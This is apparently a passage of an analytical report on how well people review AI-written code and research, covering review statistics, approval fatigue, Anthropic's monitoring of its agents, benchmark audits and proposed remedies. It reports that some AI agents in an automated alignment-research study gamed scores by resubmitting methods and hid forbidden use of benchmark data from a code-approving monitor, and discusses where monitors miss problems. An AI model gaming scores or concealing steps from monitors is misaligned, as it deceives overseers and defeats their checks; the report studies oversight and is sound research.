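| Pull requests | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Reviewed, June 2026, weighted by contributors | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
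|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77–78% | 79% | 78% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI detected | none | 71% | 78% | none | 1.4 |
| Fleet operators | 44–55% | 20% | 44% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

The third column counts every pull request equally, so a few very busy projects can dominate it. It seems to show that people review AI-written code less often and have almost stopped reviewing the work of fleet operators, but this may not be true of the average project. Suppose ten projects have the same number of contributors. Nine review 80% of their AI pull requests, and the tenth, which produces half of the AI pull requests, reviews 60%. The pooled rate is 70%, but the average project reviews 78%.

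When Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of regular contributors, the gap between AI and other pull requests disappeared. The decline for fleet operators also disappeared, because their weighted rate averaged about 42% in early 2024. The pooled rate is a better measure of how much code projects merge without review, while the weighted rate better reflects what most developers do.

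Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts only by volume and did not check whether AI had written their code, so the fleet figures do not measure how people treat AI. An account that updates version numbers 300 times a quarter may not need a reviewer each time.

The fall in comments is harder to dismiss, because it occurred in every group and also when Bodkin and colleagues looked only at projects active throughout the study. But the published totals imply that pull requests also grew. The average reviewed pull request with no detected AI had about 370 changed lines in early 2024 and about 600 in June 2026. Comments per pull request fell 24%, from about 1.45 to 1.10, while comments per thousand lines fell 54%. So more than half of the decline in comments per line comes from larger pull requests. In June 2026, reviewers left about 1.1 comments per pull request, with or without signs of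 AI.

If errors increase in proportion to the amount of code, reviewers who leave slightly fewer comments on much larger changes are missing more errors. They may be missing very little if the extra lines are mostly routine or generated files, which Bodkin and colleagues did not exclude. Many AI tools also leave no trace, so some of the code in the first row is AI-written, which may partly explain why the two comment rates converged.

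### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests written by AI grew to about 90%, and the total number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

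The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while silent approvals (those without comments) roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for thorough reviews and clicked "approve" on the rest. That could be rubber-stamping, or they may have sensibly focused on the changes that needed their effort. A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong also leaves a silent approval.

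Some of the evidence suggests that reviewers were not simply neglecting AI-written code. AI-written pull requests were no less likely than human-written ones to receive a human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. But few pull requests were still written by humans, and those may have been unusual. Across the company, automated review replaced some human review, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* concludes that the company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers rather than by having them review faster.

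Quality did not visibly suffer. The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell by about a fifth, because reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 1.8.

### What a flat revert rate can show

A developer reverts a change after somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. The revert rate therefore depends on how many errors there are, how many of them people notice, and how often people choose to revert. In this invented example, the error rate doubles but the revert rate stays the same.

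| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors merged | 40 | 160 |
| Errors noticed | 20 | 40 |
| Changes reverted | 10 | 20 |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors nobody has noticed | 20 | 120 |

Here people notice half of the errors before the change and only a quarter afterwards. That could easily happen if they spend less time reading the code, since people find some old mistakes by reading it. Developers with an AI agent may also find it easier to patch a faulty change than to revert it, which would lower the revert rate even if quality did not improve.

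A flat revert rate is still evidence that AI did not cause many errors that crashed the product or blocked other developers. People would have noticed most of those errors quickly, and reverts should have risen faster than pull requests. The rate is much weaker evidence against subtle errors, or errors that take longer to surface than the study lasted.

Research has even less of this protection. When software fails, users often notice within days, but a misleading abstract, like the one in the wetlands paper, causes no visible failure. The closest equivalent to reverting code is correcting a paper after a failed replication, and nobody tries to replicate most results.

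### How often users click "approve"

Coding agents also ask for approval while they work. By default, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this practice leads to approval fatigue. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic data showing that users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, gives the figure as 97% and says that manual review "can become habitual".

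By itself, a 97% approval rate proves nothing, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A test with commands known to be dangerous is much more informative because it gives a catch rate. The software blog Hyrax reports that in one such test, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

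This looks like fatigue, but people who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quick clickers from the beginning. They may also have become more reluctant to object rather than worse at recognising danger, and their rate of false alarms would help distinguish the two. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, since it was replacing manual approval with the classifier.

Hyrax adds that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. That may be right, but the two rejection rates would differ even if users read everything with equal care. A user may reject a sensible plan because she has thought of one she likes better, whereas she has little reason to refuse a harmless command.

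People also turn the prompts off as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, describes a gradual shift towards automatic approval and suggests that trust builds steadily. jc-aiwiki's notes on the study put the use of automatic approval at about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions and above 40% among those with 750 or more. Part of the increase may come from people who always wanted automatic approval and took time to change the default.

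Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (about 9%, compared with 5% for beginners). They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong, which could be a better use of their attention. But once users turn off the prompts, interrupting is their main way to stop the agent, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusing commands at the prompts.

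These prompts are only distantly related to the final check on a piece of research. The user has to decide whether an action is safe to take, and sees no report that it passed any checks. People in the test missed most of the dangerous commands even though no verifier had told them the commands were fine.

### What reviewers say about AI-written code

Many reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, asking each person the same questions about pull requests written mainly by people and about those written mainly by AI.

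| What respondents reported | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust that the code is correct | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if something remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

About 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. Only 15% said they trust the AI's output on difficult logic if the tests pass. If people behave as they say they do, a report that the tests passed should do little to make them stop checking.

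In another question, 50.9% of respondents chose "stricter scrutiny" for AI-written code. The survey offered no matching option for human-written code, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have influenced the answers, so they draw no statistical conclusion from the figure. Respondents also reported using about three checking methods for each kind of code, but for AI-written code they more often ran or inspected tests and less often asked for an explanation.

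The answers about uncertainty are also limited because a person can block a change over a doubt only if she has one. In the experiment with silent defects, most people who missed a defect were confident that their solution was right, so a strict rule about unresolved doubts would not have stopped them.

### What reviewers say about their own thoroughness

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then analysed survey responses from 2,590 people there. About 35% of those who answered the question said that at least half the time they had not reviewed as thoroughly as they wanted. 47% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said it happened less often.

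Many respondents also described conditions that would be expected to make people skim. About 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before, and 60% encountered overly large changes more often. More than half said code review drained them more and that they had less patience for it. One interviewee said "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs [pull requests]". Another said authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

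The developers also reported some improvements. 71% agreed that their review had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as the design and purpose of a change, and 14% disagreed. Among people who used AI to help them review, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had made it worse. They did not find it easier to keep up with the volume, but people with the heaviest loads may have been the most likely to try it.

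Some of their answers also cast doubt on the GitHub records. Among respondents asked how they used AI for review, 23% had it post comments automatically and 13% posted AI-generated comments themselves without editing them. If reviewers on public projects do the same, some of the "human" comments in those records come from an AI, and human scrutiny may have fallen by more than the comment counts suggest.

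*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* draws on 1,837 Reddit threads and 1,263 web articles rather than a survey. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to label the claims in them, then used the labels to build a theory of how AI affects code review. Their central claim is that AI can make review better or worse depending on the team's expertise and how it organises the work. The theory is useful for deciding what to measure, but it can't be used to estimate how common any reviewer behaviour is. Enthusiasts and companies with products to sell write a large share of such threads and articles, and AI may have written some of them.

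### Why the answers and the records differ

The two surveys can both be right, because they make different comparisons. Newman and colleagues asked people to compare their reviews with those they did before AI, while Rahman and colleagues asked them to compare AI-written code with human-written code. Suppose a reviewer used to spend 20 minutes on every pull request and now spends 12 on those written by AI and eight on the rest. She would be stricter with AI-written code than with human-written code, but less thorough with both than she was before AI.

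The strictness people report is harder to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' finding that, by June 2025, reviewers were approving agents' pull requests more often than human ones. Reviewers may have held agents' code to a higher standard and found that it met that standard more often, but we can't tell without a measure of quality. Or people may describe the standard they believe in and follow a lower one when they are busy. Rahman and colleagues note that self-reports can differ from practice.

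Survey respondents may also be unusual. Newman and colleagues had a response rate of 9%, and people who care about code review are probably more likely to respond. If 30% of reviewers were stricter with AI and were two and a half times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up about 52% of respondents.

Even a representative survey could give the wrong impression of how most code is reviewed, because it counts people, while most of the records count reviews. In a hypothetical team of ten, six strict reviewers each approve five pull requests a week, and four lenient ones each approve 50. Most of the team is strict, but the lenient reviewers, who have the least time for each review, account for 87% of the approvals and so have the most influence on what gets in.

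The studies also covered different work. The records that Yu and colleagues used end in July 2025, whereas Newman and colleagues ran their survey a year later, when the agents were much more capable. One set of reviewers worked on open-source projects, and the other for a single company with its own rules and pressures. Rahman and colleagues recruited some respondents from the same collection of agent pull requests that Yu and colleagues analysed, so a few people may appear in both studies, but neither study compared anyone's answers with their reviews.

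The surveys, unlike the records, give some indication of why reviewers fall short. Reviewers who say they wanted to be more thorough are describing a failure to look, and more time might help them. In the study by Newman and colleagues, about 49% of respondents said code authors were more often unable to explain their own changes, compared with 26% who said less often. When an author can't explain a change, a reviewer may examine it closely and still be unable to tell whether it is right. Deference is the failure reviewers are least likely to report, because someone who defers to a passing test may believe she has checked the code.

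## Cases from AI laboratories, mathematics and benchmarks

Review records show how often people approve work, but they seldom show what later happened to a particular result. For some well-known cases, we can use published accounts to ask what the AI produced, what verified it, what a person examined and how any error was found. These accounts are least detailed for AI companies, which keep most of their research secret.

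### What approval means at Anthropic

The figure of 26% for the work that Claude leads comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). The company rated its work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes the top three levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
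|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

Less than 1% of the work was at AL4 in February 2026. By August, more than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

At AL4 a person also approves the output, but the definition sets no standard for that approval. A task counts as AL4 whether the researcher spends a day with the records of an experiment that Claude ran or just reads Claude's summary before approving. The 26% therefore measures how much work now depends on a final human check, but not how good the check is.

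According to Mint, Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

### Fifty cases a week

Anthropic also published figures on how it oversees its agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these go to people each week.

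Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People see about one in every one to two million of them this way.

Fifty cases a week is few enough for people to study each one properly. But AI systems chose the cases, so people can correct false alarms but never see what the systems failed to flag. Reading some of the other transcripts at random would reveal only common problems. If people read 300 and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the 50 million unflagged transcripts were bad, which could still mean about 500,000 bad transcripts.

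These monitors look for threats and dangerous patterns of behaviour. An agent that misreads its own control results has done nothing dangerous, so whoever assigned the task has to catch the mistake.

### When review holds up the work

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The essay warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and later says that it already has.

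An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading the code she merged would need her whole working day to read eight times as much at the same speed. Anthropic's complaint about a bottleneck is mildly reassuring, because rubber-stamping takes seconds and wouldn't cause one. Some people there must still have been reading closely. But a company that sees review as a bottleneck also has a reason to do less of it.

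At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it can merge. Anthropic tested the tool on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. People had let all of these bugs through and found them only when something went wrong.

Catching a third of these bugs is a real improvement, although the rest would still have got through. The test doesn't measure the reviewer's overall catch rate, because it left out bugs that people had caught before release. The published result also doesn't show how much sound code the reviewer would have flagged. Claude may do worse on newer bugs, because people wrote most of Anthropic's code until 2025 and a Claude reviewer may be more likely to share a Claude author's blind spots.

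### When Claude judges Claude

Part of Anthropic's evidence that Claude's code works is that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another Claude model judges the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

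People also make fewer corrections when they read less. Suppose 40 of 100 sessions contain a flaw. If staff notice and correct 30 of the flaws, and the judge finds no others, the success rate is 70%. If staff later notice only 10, the success rate rises to 90% even though the work has not improved.

This is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because some failures are impossible to overlook. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Nobody had to read the code to learn whether the jobs still crashed. In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. That reduction is strong evidence that the fixes worked as intended, but it doesn't show whether any of them broke something else.

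Anthropic also used Claude to judge research decisions. The company took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. To check for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

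So the judge doesn't simply favour AI. It could still be wrong about many individual decisions, and experts would have to judge the same moments without seeing its verdicts to find out.

### What researchers say about reading code

Bodkin and colleagues collect several public statements by people who build these systems. Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code, and also said that researchers at OpenAI increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". An OpenAI researcher known by the pseudonym roon wrote that there was "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read what one instance of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had produced. Roon thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

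Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described organisations as adopting AI in steps. He put Anthropic on the third, where automated reviews check the work and people deal only with exceptions. Anthropic quotes an employee who had not written any code for about five months, though such an employee may still read code.

These people are describing their own workplaces, so their statements are good evidence that some researchers have largely stopped reading code, but not of how many have. A researcher who still reads every line has less reason to post about it, and employees of a company that sells coding agents may like to describe how much the agents can do.

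Someone who barely looks at code isn't necessarily rubber-stamping. Selsam might study the plots, repeat an experiment with another random seed, or try the program on a case he can solve by hand. Any of these could lead him to reject the work. Roon's statement is more worrying because it describes handing the checking to a copy of the model that did the work.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours that OpenAI's agents carried out. But as Bodkin and colleagues point out, an intervention rate doesn't distinguish people who understood the code from people who saw a bad output and asked for another attempt.

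### An outside check on Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in 2026 and interviewed staff to study how far AI speeds up the company's research. It also reviewed the section on automated research risks in Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026), METR also thought the public version of the risk report understated how much the work was accelerating.

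METR exercised independent judgment, since it examined the evidence itself and disagreed with the company on some points. Its conclusions also depended on how much it saw. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that its understanding of possible obstacles to faster progress "changed several times as we received more detailed information". A reviewer with less access might have stopped at an earlier conclusion and felt just as sure of it.

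Outsiders can't repeat METR's assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. KSL reports that he defended the redactions because the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Readers of the public version therefore have to trust METR on much of the assessment.

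METR also didn't set out to assess how well Anthropic's staff check Claude's work. The closest it came was Anthropic's statement that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous contributions. If so, people still take part in most of the research and have some chance to notice errors along the way.

### Ten faults and many automated checks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that looked for ways to train ten known faults out of small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief) and making claims that a source doesn't support. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

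The score came from three to five benchmarks for each fault. On each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

They then took the geometric mean, which is zero if any of the values is zero. A method that closed half the gap on each of three benchmarks would score 50%. One that closed 90%, 60% and 0% would have the same ordinary average but score zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting another.

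Automated systems did nearly all of the checking that the study describes:

| Check | What it was meant to catch |
|---|---|
| An AI monitor read the code before training | Use of benchmark data, or of answers copied from a stronger model |
| Another monitor compared the code with the agent's written description | Descriptions that were false or left out something important |
| A separate program scored the trained model | Tampering with the scores |
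| A benchmark that the agents never saw | Methods that worked only on the benchmarks used for scoring |
| An AI system held simulated conversations with the model | Faults that reappeared in less predictable situations |

People set the rules and chose the faults. The researchers say the agents produced far more methods than anyone could check by rerunning them. Each agent therefore had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing the results, so that a person could follow the method and the agent couldn't change its reasoning to fit the outcome. These papers made human review possible, but their existence doesn't show that anyone read them.

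The researchers also monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and excluded the 2.4% (about 38) in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others concealed a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, to get past the monitor that approved the code. The true rate of cheating may be higher. If the monitoring caught 80% of it, about 48 runs were affected.

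Even with careful scoring, the winning score for a fault was probably partly due to luck, because it was the highest of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by three points (one standard deviation), the highest would be about eight points too high on average. The researchers acknowledge this bias. The unseen benchmark is a good safeguard against it, and the top-scoring method for each of the ten faults did better there than the untrained model.

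The check for damage to other abilities was more lenient. A method failed only if the new model's 95% confidence interval on a test lay entirely below the original model's. If the original model answered 60% of a 500-question test correctly, the new model could answer 52% correctly and still pass, because the two intervals would overlap. Passing the check therefore did not show that a method had done no harm.

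The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, and the best AI methods beat the best human ones. The study doesn't treat this as a direct comparison because each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to improve it after seeing a score.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored close to the released version on the ten faults. The researchers caution that this result doesn't apply to alignment as a whole, a limit that would matter a great deal to a manager who had to approve such a model for release.

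They also state that existing benchmarks could measure the ten faults in their automated research, whereas no comparable measure exists for problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't say. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated research is dangerous where flawed human judgment lets errors through, and consider their own task safer because benchmark results determine what works.

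In an earlier Anthropic project, from April 2026, Claude agents worked on how a weak model might supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, but Anthropic reports that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, but the score measured performance only in the original setting, so people could not have learned of this limit from the score.

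### Benchmarks that people had already checked

When researchers use benchmarks to decide what works, the most important human check is of the benchmarks themselves. SWE-bench gives a model a real code base and a bug report, then runs tests to check whether the model has fixed the bug. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software developers screened for fairness.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and an article in The Decoder describe OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, or 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

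The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because faults were most likely there. That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit left out the other 362.

OpenAI's choice of problems also affected which faults it could find. A test that rejects correct code eventually draws attention because strong models keep failing it, but a test that accepts wrong code makes the problem look solved, so nobody has a reason to investigate. An audit of failures is therefore likely to miss tests that accept wrong code.

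FrontierMath also contained errors, although mathematicians wrote its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a corrected version published in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Because this is a share of the whole benchmark, the comparable SWE-bench figure is 16.4%, not 59.4%. The comparison is still rough, because the SWE-bench figure counts only faults that OpenAI found in the part it examined.

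Errors like these limit what an honest solver can score. If the answer key is wrong on 10 of 100 problems, someone who solves every problem correctly gets 90. A model that scores 97 must have matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it had seen them before. Anthropic mentions in a footnote that benchmarks often stop being useful below 100% because of errors in their questions and answers.

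Many faults got past the people who checked these benchmarks, even though they had relevant expertise and were neither approving AI work nor relying on an AI's pass report. So if a laboratory later finds faults in the benchmarks that its AI reviewers depend on, it can't assume that the people who approved those benchmarks had become complacent.

### Two papers that experts rejected

Some research has no benchmark, so people have to judge it directly. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the graders rejected both of the AI agents' papers, partly because the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two research questions gave similar results.

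This is a clear case of independent judgment, but the conditions were unusually good for it. The graders had worked on the same questions themselves, so they knew what convincing evidence would look like. They had no long queue of other papers. They also knew that an AI had written these papers, which may have made them stricter.

The experts also had no favourable AI review to contradict, because the agents' own AI reviews had never recommended acceptance. The experiment shows that experts can reject weak AI research when they face no pressure to accept it, but not whether they would override a favourable review.

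### Forty-one compounds

In one chemistry case, the errors were found only after publication. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses AI and robots to make new materials. Da Silva and colleagues recount that in 2023 the project claimed to have made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks, a 71% success rate. The paper appeared in *Nature*, so the human authors and the journal had both accepted the claim.

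Two outside chemists, Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, then reanalysed the results. They concluded that none of the compounds was new and that many of the claimed discoveries came from errors of analysis or from reinterpretation. Palgrave's posts about the paper spread widely on X, and the authors eventually published a correction in *Nature*.

Da Silva and colleagues don't say what the authors checked before submitting the paper. The authors may not have looked closely at the results, may have trusted the automated analysis, or may have examined it and missed the problem. Palgrave and Schoop could find the errors because they had the expertise and enough of the evidence to repeat the analysis. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can do the same with the evidence Anthropic redacted.

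### Seven hundred mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, whose kernel has checked every step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so somebody has to check the whole argument for each of these.

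Reading the formal statements alone would take one person 18 working weeks of 40 hours, if each of the 722 manuscripts had one statement that took an hour to read. An hour may be too little, because the reader also has to understand the definitions that a statement relies on. Checking a long informal proof takes much longer. If 200 of the manuscripts had no formal proof and each took 40 hours to check, one mathematician would need about four years.

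Mathematicians also have to decide whether each result is new and worth knowing, because the kernel accepts a valid proof whether or not the theorem is already well known. The A-Lab's claims failed partly because some of the compounds were real but not new.

Mathematics has the advantage that outsiders can share the work of checking. Anyone with the files can rerun the kernel, and specialists can read the results in their own fields. They will naturally start with the most important claims and may never get to many of the others. A year without a reported error would therefore be good evidence for the results that specialists had studied closely, but little evidence for those that nobody had read.

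## Proposed remedies and how they have fared in tests

Specialists outside the laboratories will never read most AI-produced results, so the people who approve those results have to become more reliable. The right remedy depends on why they fail. Reviewers who aren't paying attention may need a reason to check the work, but those who can't follow it first need to learn enough to understand it. Researchers have tested several remedies for inattention and deference, mostly on students, pilots and people hired online, but have done much less to address a lack of understanding.

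| Failure | Remedies tried on people | Proposals still without a test |
|---|---|---|
| Does not look | Accountability, seeded errors, a second person | Reviewer rotation, audits of long approval streaks |
| Looks but defers | Judging first, evidence without a verdict, warnings | Hiding pass reports from research reviewers |
| Looks but cannot tell | Help from an AI assistant | Comprehension audits |

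### Making people answer for their decisions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors, both when the aid missed an event and when it gave bad advice.

Airline pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference, although pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite an earlier study by the same group for this link, and expect AI researchers to be more careful if they might be audited. But conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, in which case telling the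 others that they are accountable would change little. Pilots are also already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction may not have added much.

Accountability also requires somebody to find the mistakes. A laboratory could have a colleague recheck a random 5% of a reviewer's approvals. If the reviewer approves 100 results a month and 0.2% of them contain silent errors, the colleague would find one about every eight years. Because rechecks would so rarely catch a wrong approval, the colleague would have to ask what the reviewer examined and why she was satisfied.

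### Planting errors on purpose

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports also show screeners artificial ones. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. If not, it records a miss. The screener learns the result within seconds, and the airport can measure how often screeners catch the inserted threats.

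Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for people who oversee AI agents. They suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without doing the job better.

The number of planted errors limits what an organisation can learn. Suppose a laboratory plants 50 errors in work that its verifier has passed, and the reviewer catches 20. Her estimated catch rate, p, is 40%. With n for the number of planted errors, an approximate 95% interval is

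p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.40 ± 0.14.

A reviewer who catches 20 of 50 planted errors could easily have a true catch rate anywhere from 26% to 54% on errors like these. If she catches 15 of the next 50, her manager can't conclude that she has become less careful, because chance alone often produces a difference that large. With 200 planted errors in each period, a fall from 40% to 30% would just reach statistical significance.

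The laboratory can also estimate how many real errors she missed, using a method that the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed for software in the 1970s. If she found four real errors in the same work and catches 40% of real errors, there were probably about ten, and six remain. But if real errors are harder to catch and she finds only 20% of them, there were about 20, and 16 remain.

Real errors are probably harder to catch than planted ones. People can only plant errors they can think of, so planted errors tend to be of familiar kinds. They also tend to contradict the rest of the paper, since changing a number in a table leaves the old number in the text. The misleading abstract in the wetland paper contained no such obvious clue. A laboratory could make its test more realistic by reusing mistakes that its AI systems made and people discovered after approval, but the test would still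 leave out mistakes that nobody has found.

Planted threats also don't guarantee effective screening at airports. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, years after projected threat images had become routine there. The two kinds of test aren't directly comparable, because investigators can carry items on their bodies as well as in their bags.

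Planting errors may improve reviewing as well as measure it, because it makes errors less rare. In the earlier signal detection example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 received 980 sound results and two silent errors, and her best policy caught only 44% of errors. Planting 18 more errors would bring the error rate back to about 2%. If she treats every error as possibly real, her best policy would catch about 84%. She would find 1.7 of the two real errors on average instead of 0.9, but she would also object to about 160 sound results instead of 16. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long each false alarm takes to resolve.

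### Changing who reviews, and when

Yu and colleagues propose three remedies but have not tested them. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of an AI agent's pull requests, add a second inspection when one person approves many in a row, and display to reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside data on later defects.

A long streak of approvals would be a useful warning of rubber-stamping only where reviewers often have reason to object. In the GitHub records that Yu and colleagues studied, reviewers approved 36.8% of the time in the later period. If decisions were independent, ten approvals in a row would happen about once in 22,000 tries. But when a good verifier leaves only two errors in 1,000 results, even a perfect reviewer has a 55% chance of approving 300 in a row. An organisation that audited every such streak would mostly audit reviewers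 who had done nothing wrong.

A reviewer rotated onto a project may be more alert but know less about it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a version of rotation that partly avoids this problem, in which people alternate between doing a task with AI and doing it without. The reviewer could stay with her project and keep practising the skills she needs to judge it. Nobody has shown how often she would have to switch.

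### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who looks at the work may still defer to the tool. Designers have tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing, such as having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the tool's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test.

In one experiment, 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they answered first and could then revise, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how people chose the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

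| Outcome when the AI was wrong | No AI | Ordinary AI advice | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | 51% | 27% | 26% |

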